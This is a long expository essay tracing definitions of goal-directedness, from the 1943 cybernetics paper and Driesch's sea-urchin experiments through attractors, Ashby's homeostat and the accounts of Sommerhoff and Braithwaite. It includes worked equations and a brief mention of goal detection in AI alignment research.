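# Defining goal-directedness as return to a target despite disturbance, from 1943 to the present

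## The idea of defining a goal by return after disturbance

A torpedo following a ship, an embryo growing into a sea urchin and a person walking to the station all seem to aim at something. This property is called goal-directedness. Biologists, engineers and philosophers have argued about it for most of a century because it is hard to say what makes something goal-directed.

Teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve, had a poor reputation among scientists by the 1940s. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow blamed this chiefly on definitions that placed the cause later in time than its effect. If a torpedo turns left because it is going to hit the ship, for example, then an event that hasn't happened yet explains one that has. Goals could instead be attributed to a mind, but nobody believes that a torpedo turns because something inside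 it wants the ship, and hardly anyone believes the equivalent about an embryo. Even for a person, this explanation is incomplete, because one still has to say what it is for a mind to aim at something.

According to most proposals since 1943, a system aims at an end if it keeps reaching that end despite obstacles. William James had the main idea in 1890, in a passage quoted in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. With nothing in the way, iron filings move toward a magnet much as Romeo moves toward Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can change as much as necessary.

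The philosopher Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes, and in the end rejects, the modern version of this idea, in which a goal-directed system is roughly one that tends to maintain some state despite internal and external disturbances. Bedau's example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays near 90 percent. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change the rate at which they take water out of the blood, the muscles change the rate at which they release water into it, and the concentration returns to that level. The concentration a moment before causes each change in the kidneys, so no cause lies in the future. The goal enters the description only when someone compares many histories, some disturbed and some not, and finds that they finish in the same state.

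### Equifinality and the divided sea urchin

Embryologists had observed this pattern well before anyone built a homing torpedo. Its older name is equifinality, which Von Bertalanffy's *General System Theory* (1968) defines as reaching the same final state from different initial conditions and in different ways.

The classic case of an embryo developing normally despite a disturbance came from an experiment meant to show the opposite. In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo. Roux concluded that each cell's fate was already fixed. Hans Driesch agreed, and in the spring of 1891 he set out to confirm the result in sea urchins, whose first two cells can be shaken apart. Kearl describes the method in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*. Driesch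 shook about a hundred two-celled embryos vigorously in a little sea water for some five minutes, which yielded perhaps ten separated cells. He collected about fifty in total, of which thirty survived the first divisions. They divided just as half an embryo would, so Driesch expected half-larvae, but they grew into whole larvae that were smaller than normal and otherwise complete. In 1910 Jesse Francis McClendon got the same result in frogs by separating the cells instead of killing one.

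Two whole eggs fused together also give one normal sea urchin. Driesch thought that no physical process could do this and inferred that a soul-like factor guides development toward the finished organism, a doctrine known as vitalism. Von Bertalanffy replied that physicists had been studying the wrong systems. In a closed system the final state depends on the initial one, so a planet that starts in a different place will end in a different place. An organism is an open system, with matter and energy flowing through it, and open systems that reach a steady state must show equifinality, meaning that they reach the same final state from different initial states.

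That answers Driesch, but it also undermines von Bertalanffy's hope that equifinality would distinguish organisms from physical devices. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality* notes that computer models have blurred the distinction. Much simpler things blur it too. A pendulum slowed by friction comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it started, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* points out, and few people would say a pendulum has a goal. Later critics based their main objection on cases like this.

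The embryo's tolerance also has limits. Driesch's cells had separated along a plane running from the top of the egg to the bottom. When a Swedish school of embryologists led by John Runnström and Sven Hörstadius separated the top from the bottom instead, the fragments usually did not grow into complete embryos. A claim that a system reaches "the same end from different starts" should therefore specify which starts, and mathematics helps with this.

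### Attractors and basins

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible conditions and a rule by which the condition changes. The set is the state space, and each condition is one point in it. A pendulum needs two numbers to fix its point, an angle and a speed. An embryo would need a huge number of them. The smallest example that shows everything necessary has a single number, x, and the rule

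dx/dt = x − x³

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. When the right-hand side is positive x grows, and when it is negative x shrinks.

The system rests where the right-hand side is zero, which happens at −1, 0 and 1 because x − x³ = x(1 − x)(1 + x). The expression is positive between 0 and 1, so x rises toward 1, and negative above 1, so x falls back toward 1. By symmetry, x moves toward −1 from any starting point below 0.

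*Flows on the Line*, a set of course notes in theoretical biology from Dynamics of Living Systems, derives a quicker general test for whether a rest point is stable. A small displacement from a rest point changes at a rate equal to the displacement times the slope of the right-hand side there. If the slope is negative, the displacement shrinks and the point is stable, and if it is positive, the displacement grows. Here the slope is 1 − 3x². At 0 it equals +1, so a small displacement grows like e^t. At −1 and 1 it equals −2, so a small displacement shrinks like e^(−2t), halving about every 0.35 units of time.

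The stable points −1 and 1 are attractors, states that the system approaches from nearby and then stays in. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends in that attractor. The basin of 1 is every x above 0, the basin of −1 is every x below 0, and 0 is the border between them.

When the system dx/dt = x − x³ is pushed away from 1, it returns only if x is still above 0. A push to 0.2 moves it four fifths of the way to that border, but dx/dt there is 0.2 − 0.008 = 0.192, which is positive, and x is back at 0.9 after about 2.3 units of time. It approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so any definition based on return has to count approach as return. A push to −0.1 is not much larger, but dx/dt there is −0.099, so the system goes to −1, where it is as stable as it was at 1.

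This gives the idea of returning to an end a definite meaning. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal as an attractor of a kind found only in systems far from equilibrium. Other authors distinguish goals from attractors, because attractors can be found mathematically but someone must still specify which states count as the goal. Those states are the target set, which can contain more than one point. For human body temperature, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* gives a range of roughly 35 to 40 degrees Celsius. The target can also move. If the state of a homing missile includes its distance from the plane it is chasing, the target set is "distance zero", however fast the plane flies.

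Basins are harder to measure than to define. The basin of 1 extends infinitely to the right, yet a push of slightly more than 1 to the left is enough to escape it. Meyer (2015), who clarifies what ecologists mean by resilience in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, concludes that the distance to the border in the direction of the likely push can matter more than the basin's overall size. Basins have stranger shapes in systems with many variables. Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) reports work by Yuanzhao Zhang and Steven Strogatz on a ring of coupled oscillators, where more than 99 percent of a basin's points lie on long tentacles that a cube around the attractor misses. Testing a complicated system only with small pushes near its resting state will therefore reveal little about most of its basin.

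### Disturbing the state and disturbing the rules

Both pushes above moved x and left the equation alone. A push of this kind is a state perturbation. A disturbance can also alter the surroundings or the rule itself, and then it is a parameter change. Meyer's example adds a constant, the parameter μ, to the same equation:

dx/dt = μ + x − x³

When μ is 0, the system is the same as before. When μ is −0.2, the right-hand attractor moves from 1 to about 0.88, and the border of its basin moves from 0 to about 0.21. A push to 0.2, from which the system recovered before, now sends it to the left-hand attractor. When μ is −0.5, the right-hand attractor no longer exists, and a system resting at 1 drifts left without any push and settles near −1.19. Setting μ back to 0 does not return the system to 1, because x is by then in the basin of −1.

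Sea-urchin embryos respond to both kinds of disturbance. Shaking two cells apart is a state perturbation, and the embryo recovers from it. Driesch's colleague Curt Herbst changed the sea water instead. Lithium salts produced larvae with the gut lining outside the body, a form as regular as the normal one. In water without sulphates, the larvae kept the radial symmetry of their earliest stages. Some kept it even after Herbst returned them to ordinary sea water, much as x stays at −1 after μ returns to 0.

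The distinction between state perturbations and parameter changes matters for any definition of a goal, since a system can withstand one kind of disturbance and fail immediately under the other. James's example includes both. Carrying Romeo to another street is a state perturbation, and building a wall across his path is a parameter change. Philosophers later described what Romeo does as plasticity, the ability to reach the same goal from different starting points or by different paths, and persistence, the tendency to correct course when something deflects the system.

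Whether a system counts as returning after a disturbance depends partly on how it is modeled. Meyer notes that the modeler chooses what to treat as state and what to treat as a parameter. The parameter μ can be treated as a second state variable whose rate of change is zero, and a change in μ then becomes a state perturbation from which the system never recovers. The modeler also chooses the system's boundary. When many starting states end in one, the system no longer carries a record of where it began, and *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that this information must pass to something outside the agent. In DNA replication, nucleotides scattered anywhere in a solution end up in one precise sequence, and the record of where they started goes into the surroundings. If the boundary is wide enough to include those surroundings, the convergence disappears. On this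 view, whether a physical system is goal-directed can depend on what one counts as the agent. That is awkward for anyone who wants goals to be facts about things regardless of how they are described, but a definition can still work if it specifies the system first.

### Behavior and mechanism

Suppose two different objects both obey dx/dt = x − x³. One is a bead in thick syrup, sliding along a track with dips at −1 and 1 and a hump at 0, at a speed proportional to the steepness of the track. The other is a motorized cart that measures its own position and sets its velocity accordingly. Near 1, the cart's velocity is about minus twice its displacement from 1, so the error drives the correction, an arrangement engineers call negative feedback. Both objects return to 1 if moved to 0.2, but not if moved to −0.1.

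A definition based only on behavior has to classify the bead and the cart the same way. Adding a requirement for a certain mechanism can include the cart and exclude the bead. A behavioral definition can be applied to an organism or machine whose internal workings nobody has examined, but it also counts many things like the bead as goal-directed.

Whether a goal is defined by behavior or by a stored plan matters in practice for trained AI systems, because a network may steer reliably toward an outcome without any internal planning, and a search for a stored plan would then find nothing. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) call detecting goals that might otherwise go unnoticed a key aim of AI alignment research, but doubt that observing behavior or probing a model's internal states can measure goals objectively.

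Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, classes the 1943 paper and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite's account among the older proposals that rely only on patterns of behavior, and those of Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel among the ones that add conditions on the mechanism or on what would happen in other circumstances. The 1943 paper does not fit the first group neatly, because Rosenblueth and colleagues set out to study only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure, but then required that a purposeful object receive signals from its goal, which is a claim about how the object works.

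## The 1943 cybernetics paper and Ashby's homeostat

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. It had to predict from tracking data where an enemy plane would be when the shell arrived. The project did not succeed, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, identifies it as the source of Wiener's idea that purposeful behavior closes the gap between a current state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow wrote up the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a seven-page paper of 1943, which helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

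### Sorting behavior

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behavior as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and most of their paper classifies kinds of behavior. Behavior is active when the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone's behavior is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the energy the bird uses stays outside its body.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behavior into purposeful and random. Behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague and relied on examples. People design roulette wheels to have no purpose. A clock's maker has a purpose and the clock runs in an orderly way, but it works toward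 no particular final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but nothing in it brings the bullet to the target, and its owner can fire it at random. A torpedo that steers toward ships is different because reaching the ship is part of how it works. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to the mouth, but does not choose which muscles to contract. An experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the brain therefore produces a movement without setting off a purpose.

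Purposeful behavior may or may not involve feedback, meaning signals from the goal that modify the behavior while it is happening. A homing torpedo receives such signals until it reaches the ship. A frog striking at a fly can't use feedback, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles.

Behavior with feedback can also be predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, but a cat runs toward the place where the mouse is about to be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow ranked shooting with a sling or a bow higher still. They guessed that the nervous systems of rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order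 predictions, and that this might partly separate people from other mammals.

### Control by the error

The 1943 paper reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior with feedback, in which what the object does is controlled by the error, the difference between its present state and the final state. Engineers had long used this arrangement. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of such devices, traces them back to a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC, which kept its water level constant much as a toilet tank does. The chapter credits the 1943 paper with first clearly linking such devices to the behavior of animals.

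This definition does not mention recovery from disturbance, which follows from it only when conditions are favorable. If a current swings a torpedo ten degrees off course, the error grows by ten degrees, and steering that responds to the error turns the torpedo back. But control by the error is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery. The bead in syrup from the previous section recovers without measuring any error, and a machine can respond to its error at every moment and never recover.

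The paper is also inconsistent about feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back", and a few lines later they list purposeful behavior without it: the frog, a snake striking at a frog, and a machine set to hit a glowing object but unable to detect light. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that "feed-back" has two meanings in the paper. A signal from the goal must start any purposeful act, but only a teleological act stays under the control of such signals until it ends.

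This works for the frog, which sees the fly before it strikes. It does not work for the machine, which never gets a signal from the glowing object, although the person who aimed it did. If the fly moves once the strike has begun, the frog misses, whereas a torpedo would turn to follow its target. Both count as purposeful in the 1943 classification, so behavior can be purposeful in that sense without being able to recover from a disturbance.

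### Overshoot

Control by the error can fail even when every correction points the right way. Suppose a machine measures its error x, makes a correction of g times x, and then measures again. The new error is

x(next) = x − gx = (1 − g)x

where g is the gain, the strength of the response. This rule is simpler than any real machine, and the 1943 paper contains no equations, but it is enough to show the problem. Starting from an error of 8:

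| Gain g | Successive errors |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27, 40.5 |

With a gain g of 0.5, the machine approaches the target from one side. With a gain of 1.5, it overshoots every time, but by less and less. With a gain of 2.5, it responds to an error of 8 by moving 20, lands 12 away on the other side, and misses by more at each further step. The error shrinks toward zero whenever g is between 0 and 2. When g is exactly 2, the error alternates between 8 and −8 forever. The motorized cart in the previous section did not have this problem because it corrected itself continuously, whereas this machine moves based on a measurement that is out of date by the time the movement ends.

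Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine that follows a moving light. If it overshoots badly, it receives an even stronger stimulus from the other side, swings back further, and keeps swinging more widely until it misses the light. They compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when they are asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

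The comparison began as a guess about patients based on machines. Wiener recalled, in a passage that Nahas quotes, that he and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot and oscillate when they tried to pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth answered at once that it was a well-known condition called purpose tremor. Because of this resemblance, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Similar patterns of movement are weak evidence for a claim about a brain region, but physiologists could investigate the claim.

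The patient is also an awkward case for defining goals by return. The hand does not come back to its course after a deviation, yet the patient is plainly trying to drink. Defining goals by control through the error works better here, provided that the feedback still counts as negative. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" leaves that in doubt, since it states that badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

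### Taylor's criticism and the car

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) examines the 1943 paper's definitions one by one. He notes that if behavior is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object behaves whenever the things around it move. He also objects that the paper defines a goal by a "correlation" with another object or event but never explains the word, which he takes to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, a great many endings count as goals. For example, a clock that runs down at midnight has reached a final condition related in time to another event, although the 1943 paper gives a clock as an example of a machine without a goal.

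Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, which ran directly after his paper in the same journal. They complained that there was "little, if anything" in the 1943 paper to which Taylor did not object. They also offered a new case, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behavior if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering instead of a human driver.

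The car turns when the man on the road turns, so he has the same reason to jump behind a tree whether a driver or a mechanism is steering. But the chase alone does not show what the goal is, since a driver might want to frighten the man or return his wallet. To tell these goals apart, one would have to disturb the chase, for example by having the man stop, and see what the car does next. So the example supports treating drivers and mechanisms alike better than it supports inferring a goal from undisturbed behavior.

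Rosenblueth and Wiener also made a concession that mattered more than the car example. As Nahas points out, they now allowed passive behavior to be purposeful, and gave a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. A compass needle swings back to north after a push, but it supplies no energy of its own and measures no error. If it counts as purposeful, it is hard to see why anything that settles into a resting position should not.

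Taylor's rejoinder followed immediately. He accepted the complaint that he had criticized the definition without offering one, and proposed that an agent behaves purposefully when it desires some outcome and acts on a belief about how to get it. He used both words broadly. On his account, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes, and pointed out that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had published virtually the same thesis as the cyberneticians in 1917, including the examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

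On Taylor's account, the car has a purpose only while a person drives it, unless the mechanism has beliefs and desires of its own. This excludes the compass and the clock from the things that have purposes. It also excludes Driesch's sea urchins, unless embryos have beliefs, and it doesn't explain how a desire steers behavior. The two sides disagreed in part because the cyberneticians wanted a term for what the driver and the mechanism have in common, while Taylor wanted one for what only the driver has.

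### A goal that does not exist

In 1959 another philosopher, Israel Scheffler, raised an objection that concerns only human beings, so denying that machines have goals does not answer it. A man who spends his life seeking the Holy Grail behaves purposefully. But if the Grail does not exist, he receives no signals from it and can never stand in any relation to it in time or space, and the 1943 paper requires both.

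The best reply is that the signals need not come from the goal. To control itself by its error, a system needs information about its present state and a standard to compare it with, and the standard can be inside the system. *The Things We Do* gives the example of a car's cruise control. When the driver presses a button at 65 miles per hour, that speed becomes the system's goal, though nothing on the road signals that speed to it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* applies similar reasoning to a person looking for misplaced car keys, arguing that past experience, not a future event, guides the search.

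The psychologist William Powers later built a theory of behavior around internal standards of this kind. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he names four blunders that delayed the revolution cybernetics had promised in psychology. One was misidentifying the signals when applying the model of a control system, and another was failing to describe control from the point of view of the system doing it. The phrase "signals from the goal" looks like an example of both.

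This reply lets the Grail seeker have a purpose, but it makes his goal something stored in him, which can't be defined by studying only inputs and outputs. He is also less like a cruise control than the reply suggests. A cruise control can compare 60 with 65 and respond to the difference, but the seeker has no running measure of his distance from the Grail, only an idea of what it would be like to find it. A behavioral definition could instead describe what he would do if he found the Grail, and planting a convincing cup could test that description. But his goal would then depend on how he would behave in a situation that may never arise.

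### Ashby's essential variables

A machine with a gain of 2.5 gets worse the longer it runs, and the 1943 account includes no way for that gain to change. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who directed research at Barnwood House hospital in Gloucester, built a machine that could change its own settings. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) introduces the problem with a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. The kitten may sniff at the flames, stalk them or walk into them. An experienced cat sits at a comfortable distance, moving back when the fire burns fiercer and closer when it burns low. Ashby wanted to know what kind of mechanism could change in this way, and why the change is usually for the better.

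Ashby first had to define "better". He defined behavior as adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables within physiological limits. Essential variables are quantities that must stay in a certain range for the animal to survive. He rejected the suggestion that adaptive behavior means responding correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" could only mean whatever the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do.

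Blood sugar is one of the variables that Ashby said an animal must keep within limits to survive. Below a concentration of about 0.06 percent the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 percent other harm follows. When the level falls toward the lower limit, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver release glucose, and the animal also grows hungry and eats. When the level rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin, the liver removes glucose from the blood, and the kidneys excrete some in the urine. A cat also keeps its skin temperature within limits by moving closer to a fire or away from it. Ashby saw no difference in principle between regulation by a gland and regulation by behavior, such as walking to a river for water.

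Ashby thus defined adaptive behavior as the behavior of a system that is stable in a region of its state space, where every essential variable is within its limits. The system uses feedback to stay in that region or return to it. In support, he quoted the psychologist William McDougall, who contrasted a billiard ball with a guinea pig. The ball stays wherever a push leaves it, while a guinea pig taken from its hole runs back and tries to get around any obstacle put in its way. McDougall thought this behavior distinguished living things and never used the word "stability", but Ashby thought McDougall could hardly have picked a clearer example of it.

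Ashby applied the definition to much of human life. A roof, for example, keeps the skin dry, and a car's brakes limit the stress on its passengers' bones. He was less sure that it covered everything, and asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He left the question open, saying only that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. This is a serious difficulty for a general definition of goals, because essential variables define only one goal, survival, and a Grail seeker who knowingly starves on the journey is pursuing another.

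### The homeostat

Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* dates Ashby's homeostat to 1947. The machine has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage on the wire depends on where the magnet points. The unit converts this voltage into a current proportional to the magnet's deviation from its central position. The current flows through coils in the other three units, turning their magnets, and also feeds back into the unit itself. Each coil has one control for the current's direction and another for its strength.

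If the water damps the magnets enough, the deviation x₁ of the first magnet changes approximately according to

dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

and the other three follow equations of the same form. Each a combines a direction and a strength, so there are sixteen of them. With some values of the a's, all four magnets move to the center and resist any attempt to displace them. With others, the magnets swing away from the center faster and faster. Random connections are a poor bet even in simple devices: Ashby remarks that a thermostat assembled at random would have only an even chance of being stable.

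In the homeostat the a's could change automatically. Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position put a different set of directions and strengths into that unit's inputs. He took the values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together had 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations. The machine then worked as follows:

1. The currents move the magnets according to the present a's.
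2. If every magnet stays within about 45 degrees of the center, the switches do not move and the a's stay the same.
3. If a magnet swings past about 45 degrees, its current becomes strong enough to close a relay.
4. The relay makes that unit's switch step to its next position, which changes the a's in that unit's equation.
5. As long as the magnet stays out there, the switch steps again every two or three seconds. Once a new position brings the magnet back, the relay opens and the switch stops.

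An unstable setting drives one of the homeostat's magnets past 45 degrees, which makes the switches change the setting. Once a setting is stable, nothing moves the switches, so it remains. No part of the machine compares settings or predicts which will work. Ashby used the word "ultrastable" for systems that replace unstable settings in this way.

Ashby recorded how the homeostat responded when he interfered with it. In the simplest trial, a single unit fed back into itself, so its equation was dx/dt = ax, which is stable when a is negative. When Ashby pushed the magnet aside, it returned. He then reversed the connection by hand, which changed a from negative to positive. The magnet swung past the critical angle, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to be stable. After a second reversal, the switch went through three unstable settings before it reached a stable one.

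In a test with two units of the homeostat, Ashby set the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and let a switch set the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. When he reversed the connection he controlled, the machine became unstable, and the switch soon reached a setting that reversed the other connection too. The two reversals cancelled out, so the loop was stable again.

Ashby also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the machine. He joined two magnets with a light glass fiber so they could only move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until it was stable with the fiber in place. When he removed the fiber, the system became unstable again.

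In another trial Ashby acted as an animal trainer. He pushed unit 1's magnet, and if unit 2's magnet moved the same way, he forced unit 3's magnet to an extreme position, which set its switch stepping. The homeostat gave the forbidden response on the first two tests and the desired one on the next three. These are single recordings with very few units, and they illustrate the principle but don't measure how often it works.

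### Recovery from a changed rule

In the homeostat's trials, pushing a magnet aside is a state perturbation and reversing a connection is a parameter change. An ordinary system with negative feedback recovers only from pushes, because a reversed connection makes its corrections increase the deviation. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which brings a plane back to level whenever it rolls. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the automatic pilot makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but after the deviation passed the critical point, its connections would change until they leveled the plane.

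The homeostat's recovery can be explained in terms of attractors. Its complete state has eight variables, the positions of four magnets and four switches. When Ashby reverses a connection by hand, he changes the rule for all eight. The new rule also has attractors in which the magnets are centered, because some switch combinations keep the magnets stable there. Other combinations drive a magnet past 45 degrees, so the machine cannot come to rest in them. The homeostat therefore returns to the same target set but not to the same state, because the switches end up in different positions. Ashby noted that, seen as a system of eight variables, it does not differ essentially from any other stable system. Its extra ability is visible only when one watches the magnets alone.

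Ashby believed, from the way animals behave, that they must work in a similar way. The zoologist Jennings had squirted colored particles at *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. It first bent away, then briefly reversed the current of water that carried particles to its mouth, and then contracted into its tube. When it came out and met more particles, it contracted at once, without the earlier reactions. After many repetitions it broke loose and swam off. The stimulus was the same each time, so something inside the animal had changed and stayed changed, as a switch does. Ashby took this as proof that such switch-like variables exist in any determinate system that goes from one regular way of behaving to another. The proof assumes that the system is determinate, and it doesn't show what the variables are. He and Roger Conant later published a theorem that drew a more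 ambitious conclusion about the insides of successful regulators.

Another objection concerns the homeostat's target. Nahas observes that Ashby described an organism as a mechanism whose fundamental task is to keep itself alive, yet compared its regulation to keeping a ship's dials within a certain range. An animal dies if its blood sugar leaves its limits, but when a homeostat's magnet sits at 50 degrees, all that happens is that a switch steps. Ashby set that limit and could have put it elsewhere. Nahas concludes that a goal must belong to an agent, and that no cybernetic machine supplies one. A defender of Ashby can reply that who chose the target is a separate question from whether the system returns to it. The trials show only whether it returns, which may be all that an engineer or a physiologist wants to know.

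Ashby acknowledged that the homeostat has no memory. If it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it has to adapt from scratch. It also cannot cope with sudden disaster, such as a hidden spring that releases without warning, because nothing triggers its switches as it approaches the danger. Ashby did not mind this second failure because animals share it, as when a pike chasing minnows swims into a sheet of clear glass.

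The worst problem was the time needed to find a stable setting. If any one setting has a 1 in 10 chance of being stable in a given environment, and finding a setting for one environment takes a second on average, then finding one that suits N environments at once takes about 10^N / 10 seconds. That is 100 seconds for three environments and more than three billion centuries for twenty. Ashby also drew systems of equations at random and checked how many were stable. He said the results proved little, but they led him to assume that a large system is unstable unless there is evidence to the contrary.

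Ashby solved this problem by dropping the assumption that every part of the system affects every other part. If twenty separate parts each have to suit one environment, each can find its own setting and keep it while the others are still changing. With the other assumptions unchanged, the whole search then takes less than a minute. He found a natural example in Parker's experiment on a sea anemone. Parker fed it bits of meat alternating with bits of filter paper soaked in meat juice, always on one side of the mouth. After eight or ten trials, the tentacles on that side took only the meat. When Parker switched to the other side, the anemone accepted the paper again, and that side had to learn from the beginning.

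## Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel: goal-directedness as a property of the whole system

The 1943 paper tied goals to signals that an object receives from its target. This caused problems with the frog, which gets no signal during its strike, and the Grail seeker, whose target doesn't exist. Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel dropped the requirement for signals. Roughly, they held that an outcome is a goal of a system if the system and its surroundings would still have produced it in many different circumstances. No single part of the system has to contain the goal or aim at it.

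Biologists had already described the pattern these writers wanted to define. The marine biologist E. S. Russell did so in a 1945 book, one chapter of which is available in abridged form as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). He listed "the use of alternative means towards the same end" and success in the face of difficulties among the marks of goal-directed behavior. Definitions of plasticity and persistence try to make these two marks exact.

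### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Suppose a bird flies across a field 40 meters in front of a marksman, who fires when it is straight ahead of him. The shot travels at 400 meters per second, so it takes a tenth of a second to get there. To hit the bird, he has to aim ahead of it by the distance it covers in that time, which is 1 meter if it flies at 10 meters per second and 2 meters if it flies at 20.

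The direction of the gun matches a position that the bird has not yet reached, so the future seems to be guiding the present. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Sommerhoff explained matches of this kind by an earlier event that affects both sides. Here it is the speed of the bird when the marksman first sees it. That speed determines how far ahead he aims, and it also determines how far the bird will fly while the shot is in the air. Sommerhoff called the earlier factor the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common". He called the relation between the two effects directive correlation. The response (the aim) is directively correlated with the circumstances (the bird's flight) with respect to a later goal event (the hit) if, over some range of values of the earlier variable:

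1. a change in the earlier variable changes both the response and the circumstances, and
2. the changed response and the changed circumstances still match, so that the goal event follows, whereas mismatched pairs would not produce it.

If a hit requires accuracy to within 20 centimeters, a shot aimed 1 meter ahead hits the slower bird but passes well behind the faster one. A shot aimed 2 meters ahead hits the faster bird but passes well ahead of the slower one. A marksman who adjusts correctly for any speed between 5 and 25 meters per second satisfies the definition over that range.

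A second marksman who always aims 1 meter ahead would hit the slower bird just as surely, and nobody watching that one shot could tell the two men apart. But his aim would not have changed if the bird had flown faster, so it is not directively correlated with the flight. The definition thus separates skill from luck by what would have happened under other conditions. The requirement about mismatched pairs excludes cases where any aim would succeed. If a weapon filled the whole sky with shot, every aim would kill the bird, and its death would be no evidence that anyone had aimed.

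Sommerhoff's account handles the frog better than the 1943 paper did. The fly's position when the frog sees it determines where the tongue goes and, if the fly stays still, where the fly will be. The strike is therefore directively correlated with the fly's position, although there is no feedback during it. If the fly takes off, the strike no longer matches its position, because nothing the frog saw earlier determined that the fly would move.

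A system can thus be directively correlated with one variable but not with another. For example, the marksman may allow for the bird's speed but not for the wind. Sommerhoff's definition requires stating which variable changes and over what range, as was also necessary for Driesch's sea urchins. It also requires specifying the goal event, because the aim that matches the bird's flight with respect to a hit also matches it with respect to feathers falling on the grass.

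In 1958 and 1959, Ashby rewrote Sommerhoff's idea of directive correlation in the language of set theory, on notebook pages indexed under *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*.

### Braithwaite's plasticity

Braithwaite set out his account in a 1947 lecture and again in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). It considers only where chains of events end, without the common cause or the matching that Sommerhoff required.

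Consider a hungry rat that someone has just put into a maze with food at the center. What happens next depends on the state of the rat and on the circumstances around it, which Braithwaite called field conditions. Each complete set of field conditions, f, leads to one chain of events. Braithwaite collected all the sets for which the chain ends in the goal, G, and called this collection the variancy:

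V(G) = {f : under conditions f, the chain of events ends in G}

Behavior is plastic with respect to G if V(G) has more than one member.

A maze with four entrances and one inner door, which may be open or shut, gives eight sets of conditions. A healthy rat might find the food in seven, failing only when it starts from the fourth entrance with the door shut, because the door then traps it. V(G) then has seven members. If a damaged rat reaches the food only from the first entrance with the door open, its V(G) has one member, so its behavior is not plastic.

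This makes goals useful for prediction. An observer who knows that the door will be open can predict that the healthy rat will eat without knowing which entrance the experimenter will use, because all four sets of conditions that are still possible belong to V(G). Braithwaite thought such predictions were most valuable when people knew V(G) from having watched similar animals and could not have worked it out from the laws that govern the animal's body.

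Tugby points out in *Teleology* that Braithwaite's different starting positions include different environments, not just different places in one environment. Braithwaite's field conditions therefore cover parameter changes, such as a shut door, as well as state perturbations, such as a new entrance. Sommerhoff's example needs one named variable, whereas Braithwaite's can include anything that might differ.

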